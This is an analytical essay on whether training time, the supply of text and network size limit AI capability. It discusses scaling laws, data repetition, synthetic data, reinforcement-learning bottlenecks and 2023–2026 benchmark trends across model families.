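In 2023, a group that included students mentored by an Epoch AI researcher tested the argument on past AI projects. Only 95 of the 746 training runs they started with had the necessary data, and the longest of these lasted six months. That exceeded only the lowest proposed limit, 5.4 months, which was calculated by assuming that better chips, better algorithms and larger budgets all gave developers reasons to wait.

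The data fit the assumptions behind the limits less well. On average, developers used chips that were 2.5 years old, which delivered about half as much computation per dollar as the best available. Longer runs also tended to get much more computation per dollar, so most developers could have gained by training for longer. The group found no sign that developers gave up training time to get better chips.

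The group had two explanations for this. New generations of chips arrive only every one or two years, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks rarely makes a better chip available. And a company can go on using its chips after a run ends, whereas in the model their whole price is counted as a cost of that run. The group was more than 95 percent confident that the model did not describe how developers had chosen the length of their runs. They still found its limits on run length plausible, and suggested a limit of roughly six months for runs before 2030.

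Later data also suggest that developers don't always wait for new hardware. Among the five chip designs that Epoch AI studied from Nvidia's V100 onwards, the median time between a chip's release and its last use in training a leading model was 3.9 years.

In a reply, Epoch AI accepted that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and customers they would lose by releasing late. But it maintained that about a year would remain an upper limit on the length of training runs as long as chips and algorithms kept improving at recent rates.

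This is a reasonable defence, because a limit can hold even if nobody calculates it. A developer who trained for three years would probably lose to one who started two years later with better methods. But the short runs of the past are poor evidence for the formula, since pressure to release early would also have kept them short.

### Continuing from an earlier model

The race to read the human genome shows how a late start can help. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990, and in 1998 it expected to need about five more years. Craig Venter then founded a company that planned to use newer technology to finish in two. But the public project sped up in response, without having to start again, and both finished their first drafts at about the same time.

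A developer can similarly save a half-trained network and resume training it on new chips, with better data or an improved training method. The more of these improvements an existing network can absorb, the less reason the developer has to wait for them before starting. If it could absorb all of them without any drawback, it would always be best to start immediately.

In practice, some improvements are hard to transfer to an existing network. New chips may run best with lower-precision numbers or a differently shaped network, and an old network may work poorly after either change. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained for 296 days, according to Epoch AI. Its developers repeatedly changed the design during the run, and they needed that long run to discover the final design. When they later trained a new network from scratch with it, the new network needed only 20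 percent as much training and won 98 percent of its games against the original.

The time between generations could matter most if AI systems took over AI research, because each generation would help to design the next. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow such progress. It assumes that leading models take about three months to train, and notes that developers release new ones every one to two years. Once AI systems did all the research, training would take up a larger share of each cycle.

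In one version of Forethought's simple model, progress becomes unlimited after 5 months if researchers can apply every improvement immediately. If they have to keep retraining, it takes 16 months when the first training run lasts 100 days and 10 months when it lasts 30. The unlimited progress comes from the equations, and Forethought calls the work a rough research note, so the comparison between the cases is more informative than the exact times.

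Unlike parents, developers can also shorten the wait. If a better algorithm halves the computation a model needs, they can train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time. They can also improve a finished model through post-training or better tools, without starting again.

### Waiting for attempts to finish

In the simplest setup for reinforcement learning, the network has to finish its attempts at a whole batch of tasks before its parameters can change, so the slowest attempt delays the update and leaves many GPUs idle (*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026)). *WAR* (2026) cites a finding that the longest response in a batch can be tens of times longer than the median.

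Suppose the median attempt takes 10 minutes and the longest takes 5 hours. A thousand updates would then take at least 5,000 hours, or about seven months. If the longest attempt took a day, the same number of updates would take at least 2.7 years. Extra GPUs would shorten the calculation of each update, but they only marginally reduce the wait for the longest attempts, according to *Part II* (2025), which describes a training system called ROLL Flash. The network has to write tokens one at a time, and an agent also has to wait for its tools. In pre-training, by comparison, the minimum time for an update is a few milliseconds.

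*TIDE* (2026) reports that on database queries and mathematics problems, idle and poorly used GPUs wasted 17 to 40 percent of the GPU-hours in each step. In a *PEARL* (2026) experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, attempts took up 81.8 percent of the total time, even though they had four times as many GPUs as the updates. The 81.8 percent includes useful work, so it doesn't measure waste.

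The delay can also grow during training. In the experiments reported in *Libra* (2026), an agent's average attempt grew from about 2,500 tokens to about 11,500. At a constant writing speed, the longer attempt takes about 4.6 times as long.

Many developers now use asynchronous training, in which GPUs start new attempts without waiting for the slowest ones to finish. The language model GLM-5 was trained this way on agent tasks because idle GPUs were a serious problem (*GLM-5* (2026)). In the *Agent Lightning* experiments, one form of asynchronous training roughly doubled training speed.

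The drawback is that the network learns from attempts by older versions of itself. If attempts last a day and the parameters change every hour, a finished attempt comes from a network that is 24 updates out of date. Developers can limit how old the attempts may be, but a strict limit brings back some of the waiting. They could also discard the longest attempts, but *DORA* (2026) argues that these contain too much useful information to lose.

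These papers mostly promote their authors' own systems for reducing waiting, so the authors have a reason to emphasise the problem. Even so, a doubling in speed is good evidence that waiting for attempts had slowed training considerably. It also shows that developers can avoid much of that waiting on present tasks.

Reinforcement learning on tasks that last days or weeks would be harder to speed up. Faster chips would let an agent write its answers sooner, but they would not shorten a week-long laboratory experiment. In this respect reinforcement learning is more like childhood than pre-training is, because some of the experience comes only as fast as events in the world happen.

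### One training run for many copies

All the copies of a network share one training run. If a six-month run produces a network that is then deployed as a million copies, the training time comes to about 16 seconds per copy, compared with 20 years of childhood per person.

OpenAI's researchers already rely heavily on such copies. In mid-August 2026, they used 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour, according to Fortune (2026).

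An extra year of childhood would be a much greater burden than an extra year of training, because every child in every generation would need another year of care, while a developer would pay for the extra training only once, however many copies of the model it made. A company with many users can easily afford a longer run when the expense is spread across them, so competition is more likely than expense to keep runs short.

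Copying a network does not shorten the initial training run, because the run must produce a usable network before there is anything to copy. The copies also share any faults left by training, whereas people who grew up separately tend to make different mistakes.

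## Experience, training data and useful size

A longer childhood or training run helps only if it provides more to learn from. Cannell's claim that the human brain is too big for its data depends on how much experience a network of a given size can use. He got that amount from a formula that researchers fitted to language models.

### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted the results with

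L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the network's error in predicting text, measured as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. A/N^a is the extra error from having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the extra error from having too little training text. The constants A and B set the scale of these two errors, and the exponents a and b determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

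Researchers had earlier advised developers with ten times as much computation to make the network 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that network size and the amount of training text should grow about equally. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as an older model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Chinchilla was a quarter of that size but was trained on over four times as much text, and it did better on a large range of tests.

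The advice was good, but the published constants were not. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from the coloured dots in a chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which the Chinchilla team confirmed. The old constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had trained Chinchilla itself on 20. The refitted formula is

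L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658,

and it implies a ratio of about 20. A later check, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), also supports the original advice.

### A hundred times the parameters

The table applies the refitted formula to Chinchilla and to three imaginary networks.

| Parameters | Tokens | Error from size | Error from data | Total error |
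|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 0.016 | 0.075 | 1.909 |
| Unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 0 | 0.075 | 1.892 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

Giving Chinchilla a hundred times as many parameters removes four fifths of the error from limited size but none of the error from limited data. With 1.4 trillion tokens of training data, the total error cannot fall below 1.892, however large the network is. The network in the last row takes as much computation to train as the one with 7 trillion parameters, but it has ten times as many parameters as Chinchilla and trains on ten times as much text. Its predicted error is lower than that of an infinitely large network trained on Chinchilla's data.

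These differences are small in absolute terms. With an error of 1.974, the network typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14 percent, compared with about 15 percent for an error of 1.886. The predictions are also uncertain, since 7 trillion parameters is over 400 times the size of the largest network used to fit the formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the amount of computation in a training run moves further from that in the runs used to fit it.

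The formula also explains the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. For Chinchilla, 1 percent more parameters or 1 percent more text would each lower the error by about 0.0003. A developer with a fixed amount of computation therefore gains nothing by shifting some of it between parameters and text. But a network with fewer than 20 tokens per parameter still improves as it grows.

### Is the brain too big for its data?

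If each of a brain's 10^14 synapses counts as a parameter, the rule requires 2 × 10^15 items of experience, or 20 per synapse. A person who took in one item a second would have 10^9 items by about age 32, which is two million times too few. Under the rule, 10^9 items would suit a network of only 50 million parameters.

The mismatch looks just as bad under the refitted formula. With 10^14 parameters and 10^9 tokens, the error from data is 1.06 and the error from size is only 0.007. A network a thousand times smaller would have an error from size of 0.07 and do almost as well, so by this reasoning most of the brain's synapses are nearly useless.

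But the rule assumes a choice that animals do not have. A developer can make a network smaller and use the saved computation to train it on more text, but an animal cannot get a thousand lifetimes of experience by giving up 99.9 percent of its synapses. When lifespan fixes how much experience an animal gets, a larger brain is worth having as long as the benefit exceeds the food and time it takes, even if it has far more synapses relative to its experience than a developer would choose for a network.

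The result also depends on how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to and how much experience the senses deliver, and nobody knows either number. If everything a brain has learned fits into 100 billion bits, as in one estimate of its memory, the brain is equivalent to only 12.5 billion one-byte parameters. Cannell has put a lifetime of experience at 10 billion tokens in one argument and at 10^16 bits in another, which is 10^15 tokens at his 10 bits per token.

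| Size of the brain | Experience | Items needed | Items received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 parameters | One item a second | 2 × 10^15 | 10^9 | 2,000,000 times too few |
| 10^14 parameters | 10 billion tokens | 2 × 10^15 | 10^10 | 200,000 times too few |
| 10^14 parameters | 10^16 bits | 2 × 10^15 | 10^15 | Half of what it needs |
| 12.5 billion parameters | One item a second | 2.5 × 10^11 | 10^9 | 250 times too few |
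| 12.5 billion parameters | 10^16 bits | 2.5 × 10^11 | 10^15 | 4,000 times more than it needs |

The 10^16-bit figure is probably too high, because most of what the eyes see in one second repeats what they saw the second before. But the calculation can give anything from a two-million-fold shortage to a large surplus, so it cannot show that the brain is too big.

The ratio of 20 also doesn't apply to every way of learning. Diffusion language models learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. According to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), they need 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Chinchilla's rule prescribes. If two kinds of software differ that much, the best ratio for a brain could be far from 20. Children also learn in ways that a model reading text does not. *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental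 Language Models* lists physical and social interaction, inborn biases and immediate feedback.

A network can have more parameters than data and still learn general patterns. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens, or seven parameters for every token. That is 140 times as many as the rule allows, but with a suitable training method the network did better than smaller single networks trained in the same way. This is evidence that adding parameters beyond the rule's ratio can still help. The experiment did not test a ratio as high as the brain's, which would be 100,000 synapses per item at one item a second.

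A weaker version of Cannell's claim could still be true. Extra synapses probably help less when experience is scarce, and a species that added them without living longer or learning from others may have gained little. That would be one of several reasons for brains to stop growing.

### The words a child hears

Language is the easiest experience to compare, because both children and models receive it in words. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* gives about 10 million tokens for a child's first two years. *A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input* treats 5 million words as up to a year of a child's input, which is about the same rate. At 5 million words a year, a person hears 100 million words, or roughly 130 million tokens, by age 20.

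Chinchilla's training text was about 10,000 times as long as everything the 20-year-old has heard. The computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B implies about 16 trillion tokens, over 120,000 times the 20-year-old's total. Reading for an hour a day at 250 words a minute adds about 5.5 million words a year, which only doubles that total.

Estimates of how much children hear vary widely. Hart and Risley famously calculated that by age four, American parents in professional jobs had spoken 30 million more words to their child than parents on welfare. That gap alone is 7.5 million words a year, more than the total of 5 million given above. But *The education word gap emerges by 18months* points out that the study covered 42 families, only six of them on welfare, and recorded each for an hour a month. Even if children hear several times more than 5 million words a year, models still read thousands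 of times more than children hear.

Models trained on about as many words as a child hears do surprisingly well at grammar. *A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation* reports that the best come close to human competence. These models are much worse at using language. BabyLM, a competition to train such models, let them read the same text any number of times, but even its most impressive entries could not produce or understand simple questions, which children can do by age two.

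Under the scaling law, a larger network needs less data, but the saving is far too small for brain size to explain why children need so little text. Even an infinitely large network would need about 190 billion tokens to match Chinchilla's error, about a seventh of Chinchilla's training data, while a person learns from 10,000 times less text than Chinchilla. The other senses, inherited brain structure or a better method of learning must explain most of the difference, unless the scaling law fails completely for networks trained on so little data.

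### The stock of text

Developers have already trained language models on a good part of the text that people have made public. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, forecast that training sets would grow to about the size of the whole stock of this text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers trained small models on extra text. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) cites an estimate of 400 trillion tokens for the stock, about 25 times the training text of Llama 3.1 405B.

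Kim and colleagues put growth in the stock of web text at 3 percent a year, while the computation developers use for pre-training grows fourfold a year. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, four times the computation requires twice as much text.

The shortage of text could matter by 2030, because Epoch AI considered a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP feasible by then. At 20 tokens per parameter, that run would train a network of 41 trillion parameters on 820 trillion tokens, about twice the stock. At 200 tokens per parameter, it would train a network of 13 trillion parameters on about 2,600 trillion tokens, more than six times the stock. Making networks smaller to save on running costs therefore makes the shortage worse.

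### Reading the same text again

The simplest response is to train on the same text several times. Each pass over it is an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a formula for the value of repetition in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). With U distinct tokens and R epochs, the text is worth as much as

U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/15))]

fresh tokens. Four epochs are worth 3.7 times the original text and 16 epochs about 10.5 times, but no amount of repetition is worth more than 16 times. The first figure is the source of a popular rule that developers can repeat text four times with almost no loss.

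In this formula repetition can become useless but never harmful. Real networks can get worse, because they start to memorise accidental details of the text, which is known as overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for this to the scaling law. In its simplest form the penalty is

P × (R − 1) × N/U,

where P is a constant. Each extra epoch therefore does more harm to a large network than to a small one with the same text.

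They tested their law by training the network it recommended for a given amount of text and computation, and the ones that two older laws recommended. With 500 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the results were:

| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

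Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the network is choosing among, so lower is better. The largest network had the lowest perplexity, even though it had more than four parameters for every distinct token. When text was limited but computation was not, enlarging the network worked better than training it on the same text again.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated text directly with fresh text in networks of 23 million to 361 million parameters. In a second epoch, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after about

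2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

epochs, where D includes the repetitions. This is 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and 9.6 at 200. By this measure, the 2030 run could reread the stock as often as it needed at either ratio and still get more than half the value of fresh text on average.

Their results also show a limit on useful size. With 500 million distinct tokens, a network of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs had the lowest predicted error. With a billion distinct tokens, the lowest predicted error came from 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs. Beyond these points, spending more computation on either a larger network or more epochs increased the predicted error.

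This seems to contradict the success of the network with 2.2 billion parameters. But Lovelace and colleagues used different text and a different training method. Chai and Xiong deliberately used one method for all their networks, so the limit they found may disappear with another.

Researchers also disagree about how scale affects the value of repeating training text. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) conclude that four epochs are right only for networks of about 3 billion parameters trained on close to 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger networks and those with more text should use fewer. They extrapolated this from networks of at most 600 million parameters. They also found that repeated tokens lose value as the number of tokens per parameter rises, whereas Chai and Xiong found that they gain value. Chai and Xiong have the better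 method, because they read the value of a repeated token from measured results. Qin and colleagues worked backwards from a fitted formula, which can turn a tiny misfit into a large error.

The order of repetition matters too. When Chai and Xiong repeated each portion of the text several times before moving on to the next, the error was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they spread the repetitions out. They counted any difference above 0.002 as measurable.

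### Fixed text and unlimited computing

Kim and colleagues asked how good a network could become with only 200 million tokens of training text but unlimited computation. With the usual training method, networks overfitted when they were too large or were trained on the same text too many times, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

The problem went away when they increased weight decay, the common penalty on large parameter values. The best setting for the largest networks was over 30 times the usual one. Every increase in size then lowered the error, which followed

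L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

with N in billions. Parameters beyond the ratio of 20 were therefore useful, but less and less so. A network of 1.4 billion parameters was already within about 0.04 of the floor of 3.43.

Other methods got below that floor. Kim and colleagues trained several networks separately on the same text, each from different random starting values, and averaged their predictions. The members of such a group, called an ensemble, pick up different patterns, so three 300-million-parameter networks together did better than the formula predicts for a single network of any size.

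| Method, with 200 million tokens | Error |
|---|---|
| Usual method | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, 300 million parameters | 3.57 |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 |
| One network of 300 million parameters taught by an ensemble of eight | 3.36 |
| Unlimited ensemble of networks with 300 million parameters | 3.27 |
| Unlimited ensemble of unlimited networks | 3.17 |

The rows with "unlimited" are extrapolations, but the fourth row is a real network, a small one trained on a mixture of the original text and new text written by the ensemble. It did better than the predicted limit for a single huge network. The researchers estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the last row, and 3.75 times as much to match the best ensemble they actually built, which had five networks of 1.4 billion parameters.

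These experiments used between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what leading models are trained on. The gains looked steady over that range, but nobody has shown that they hold for trillions of tokens. In a more practical test, the researchers further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies that used 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent across three mathematics tests, while a single model that used all 73 billion tokens with the standard settings averaged 39.2 percent.

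For a while, diffusion models also seemed to need much less text. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025), they were still improving after 500 epochs on 100 million tokens, while ordinary models did best at about 50. But both kinds were trained with the usual weak weight decay. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison at 257 million parameters. Switching from weak to strong weight decay lowered the diffusion model's error from 3.60 to 3.48 and the ordinary model's from 3.88 to 3.42. The comparison is not exact, because the diffusion figures are upper bounds, but most of the diffusion model's advantage disappeared.

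Hiding words remained useful. When Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary models to predict the next token with some earlier tokens hidden, the error fell by a further 0.03 at 1.4 billion parameters, equivalent to training on about 1.3 times as much text. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) likewise attributes most of the diffusion models' efficiency to randomly removing tokens.

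Xu and colleagues also found a flaw in the original scaling law. The law adds the errors from size and data separately, so it predicts that a shortage of text hurts small and large networks equally. In their experiments, it hurt large ones more. The 7-trillion-parameter network in the earlier example would therefore probably gain less from its size than the law predicts.

### Synthetic text

A network can learn from new versions of a text instead of rereading the original. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had a language model rewrite each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times. A 300-million-parameter network trained on the originals and the rewrites did as well as if it had 1.48 times as much real text. The gain levelled off at about 32 rewrites. The figure rose to 1.80 times when the language model instead added explanations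 to each document, linking one part to the next.

The model that wrote the new text had 8 billion parameters and had learned from far more than those 164,000 documents, so some of its outside knowledge may have reached the smaller network. The 2025 experiments offer clearer evidence because they involved no outside knowledge. A network of 300 million parameters wrote text, and a new network of the same size trained on that text together with the original 200 million tokens. The new network did better than the first and about matched the predicted floor of 3.43 for a single network of any size. Other researchers have found that networks get worse when they learn from the output of earlier ones, but Kim and colleagues say that mixing in the real text avoided this.

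Rewriting training text may help large networks less than small ones. Qin and colleagues found that, at 20 tokens per parameter, training on paraphrases worked better than repeating the original text for networks below about 50 million parameters and worse for those above about 190 million. They extrapolate that paraphrasing gives no benefit for networks of 7 billion parameters or more. Their paraphrasing model had only 1.7 billion parameters, so a better one might give a better result. On present evidence, rewriting extends a stock of text by less than a factor of two.

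### Practice on problems with checkable answers

A network can also learn by trying to solve problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and programming. The supply of such problems does not depend on how much people have written, because the checking program provides the new information. OpenAI's gains from such practice with o1 and GPT-5 are good evidence that it works in those fields.

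However, each attempt teaches the network little. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, even if the attempt took 10,000 tokens to write. At Chinchilla's level of error, the same length of ordinary text carries about 28,000 bits. Much of that is detail nobody could predict or use, but the difference helps explain why practice needs so many attempts. Practice also needs a network that sometimes succeeds, since one that always fails gets the same verdict every time. For many kinds of work, such as writing a fair biography, no program can check the result.

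Developers often prepare a network for such problems by training it to imitate worked solutions. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training for many epochs on a small set of solutions can work better than training for one epoch on a larger set, given the same number of updates. In one comparison, a model trained repeatedly on 200 solutions also forgot less of its general knowledge. Such a network has already learned a great deal in pre-training, so the result does not mean that 200 examples could teach it mathematics from nothing.

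### Whether data limits useful size

Chai and Xiong's results show that, with one fixed training method, a fixed stock of text limits the useful size of a network. With strong weight decay, Kim and colleagues found no size at which growth became harmful, but its benefit became very small. For a network of 1.4 billion parameters, unlimited growth was projected to lower the error by about 0.04, and combining large networks into ensembles was projected to lower it by a further 0.26. A shortage of data therefore changes the best way to train more than it rules out larger networks, though it makes extra size much less useful.

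Even the stricter result allows for networks larger than today's. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, the best network for a billion distinct tokens had about 0.3 parameters per token. If that ratio held for the whole stock of 400 trillion tokens, the best size would be about 120 trillion parameters, slightly more than the number of synapses in a typical estimate for the brain. The ratio fell a little as the amount of text grew, and if it kept falling at the same rate, the best size would be nearer 20 trillion. Both figures extrapolate from small experiments to 400,000 times as much text, so either could be badly wrong. But Mistral Large 4 has only about one trillion parameters, so a shortage of text is unlikely to be what keeps it from being larger. Training a network of 120 trillion parameters this way would take about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP, eight times what Epoch AI thought the supply of power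 and chips would allow by 2030.

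## Whether more size brings more capability

According to the scaling law, a network with 100 trillion parameters would make somewhat smaller errors in predicting text, if a developer could train one. Hoel's argument also requires the larger network to succeed at things smaller ones fail at, such as finishing a research project or finding the mistake in a long proof.

### From prediction error to tasks

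The error in the scaling law is the average of −ln p over all the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the network gave each token. The same improvement in this average can reflect very different changes. If it falls by 0.001, every token may have become 0.1 percent more likely, which nobody would notice. Or one token in every thousand may have become 2.7 times as likely while the rest stayed the same. If that token is the step a proof depends on, the network has become much more useful.

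Small gains in accuracy per step matter more on long tasks. Suppose a task has 200 steps, one mistake ruins it, and a network gets each step right 99 percent of the time. It then completes the task 13 percent of the time. At 99.5 percent per step, it completes the task 37 percent of the time. On a 10-step task, the same improvement raises success only from 90 to 95 percent. A network that can detect and correct its mistakes would gain less from higher accuracy per step.

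A lower prediction error may also add almost no capability. A network can reduce its error by memorising more rare names without reasoning any better. Training on problems with checkable answers can raise a network's mathematics scores without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Prediction error is therefore a poor guide to capability unless researchers also measure performance on tasks.

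### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The broadest such measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve. A model with index score C should get a share of the questions right equal to roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − d))),

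where d is the score at which a model gets half of them right and k measures how steeply results improve. With d at 150 and k at 0.3, models at 140, 145, 150, 155 and 160 would get 5, 18, 50, 82 and 95 percent. The same five-point step adds 32 percentage points in the middle but only 13 at either end.

A small difference on the index can therefore be a large one on a particular test. In Epoch AI's data, versions of GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini about three points apart on the index solved 8 and 19 percent of the FrontierMath problems, respectively. When the index was launched, five points roughly matched a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

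The highest score on the index was 126 in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 brought it to 162 in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the top score had reached 173 by November, when the trend line was at 168. Part of the 5-point gap may come from re-estimation, since Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 150 to 152 between September and November. Either way, the plateau that Dettmers suspected in 2025 has not appeared.

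Over the same period, training computation for leading models rose about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* adds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It also reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

That capability and computing rose together doesn't show how much one caused the other, because algorithms improved too. If they improve threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the combined effect is that of 15-fold growth in computation. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithms' share is

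ln 3 / ln 15 ≈ 41 percent.

The share from better algorithms is 30 percent at the low end of Epoch AI's range (twofold) and 53 percent at the high end (sixfold). Only part of the rest comes from size. At Chinchilla's ratio, half of the growth in computation (on the same scale) goes into more training text, which leaves about 30 percent for size. If Omdia is right that the parameter counts of leading models have hardly risen since 2021, size's share is much smaller. These shares also don't fully separate the causes, because some algorithms may work well only in large networks.

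Training methods also changed during the period. Leading models without long chains of reasoning gained six points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, less than half the later rate. Despite its size, GPT-4.5 scored five points below the reasoning model o1, which was ten weeks older. Epoch AI notes that progress sped up at roughly the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Sales of AI chips grew more slowly after 2023, so a sudden increase in scale is unlikely to explain the faster progress.

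### Models of known size

The companies with the best models no longer publish their parameter counts, so outsiders can't plot capability against size for those models. Many open models, however, have their size in their names. The table uses scores from Epoch AI's data to compare models from the same developer that were released at about the same time.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Size ratio | Gain in points |
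|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | 7 billion: 98.4 | 70 billion: 113.6 | 10 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 8 billion: 115.4 | 70 billion: 125.5 | 9 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 70 billion: 125.5 | 405 billion: 129.0 | 6 | 3.5 |
| gpt-oss (2025) | 20 billion: 136.8 | 120 billion: 140.7 | 6 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 (2026) | 35 billion: 144.0 | 397 billion: 147.2 | 11 | 3.2 |

The larger model did better in every pair, which supports Hoel. But the gain has become small. An 11-fold increase in size within Qwen 3.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, added as many points as the best models gain in under three months. At five points per doubling of task length, that gain would let the model complete tasks about 1.6 times as long.

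These comparisons are imprecise, since a single model's score is often uncertain by several points either way. A larger network trained on the same text also uses more computation, so its advantage does not come from size alone. The small models may do well partly because they learned from the output of large ones. If so, the table understates the value of size, because a developer needs the large network first to make the good small one.

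Models have improved over time without getting larger, which shows that capability depends on much more than size. Meta released four generations of Llama with 70 billion parameters between July 2023 and December 2024, and their scores rose from 113.6 to 122.6, 125.5 and 127.4. This 14-point gain in 17 months was nearly as large as the gain from a tenfold increase in size within Llama 2. In September 2023, Falcon-180B and Mistral 7B both scored about 112, although Falcon-180B had 26 times as many parameters. By April 2026, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion were active, scored 16 points higher than Llama 3.1 405B.

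Some of this progress may be illusory, because developers can tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open models do this more aggressively. But tuning is unlikely to explain all 16 points, since the index draws on many different tests.

### Expensive models and cheaper rivals

In June 2026, Anthropic added a tier of Claude models called Fable above its previous best, Opus. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus 4.8. It scored 5.7 percent higher on an index of ten tests run by the company Artificial Analysis, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. It also answered more factual questions correctly. Among open models, accuracy on those questions rises with size, so Fable 5 may have been larger than any model Anthropic had previously released to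 the public. But better training text could also explain the higher accuracy.

Anthropic's cheaper Opus tier quickly caught up with its Fable tier. Anthropic released Opus 5 six weeks after Fable 5, and Epoch AI at first gave the two models 159 and 161 points. The Decoder reports that they tied in software engineering, while an average task on the Artificial Analysis index cost $2.03 with Opus 5 and $2.75 with Fable 5.

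The same thing happened in September 2026, when Opus 5.5 caught up with Fable 5.1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also caught up with Fable 5.1 that month. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave both 53 points on its index, but Astra cost $3.26 a task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. The expensive tier led again in November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2. The scores below come from Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* and, for Fable 5.1, from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

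| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (software engineering) | 56.3% | 62.3% | 69.9% |
| RoboDojo (controlling a simulated robot) | 27.6% | 39.4% | 64.9% |

The gap between the tiers depends on the task. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Opus 5.5 scored 58.7, but on a test of using a computer they were two points apart. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi finds Fable 5.2 not noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. This fits the idea that a slightly more reliable model has the largest advantage when many steps in a row must go right.

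None of this shows how much size contributed, because Anthropic has not said how many parameters any of these models has. Opus 5.5 could be a smaller network with better training, or one as large as Fable 5.1 that Anthropic runs more efficiently. Price is only a rough clue to size because it also depends on profit margins, chips and demand. The step from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 is a little more informative. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price 20 percent below Fable 5.1's, and the company says the new model writes up to 30 percent faster. More active parameters would normally make a model slower and more expensive to run on the same chips, so a larger size probably does not explain why Fable 5.2's RoboDojo score was more than double Fable 5.1's.

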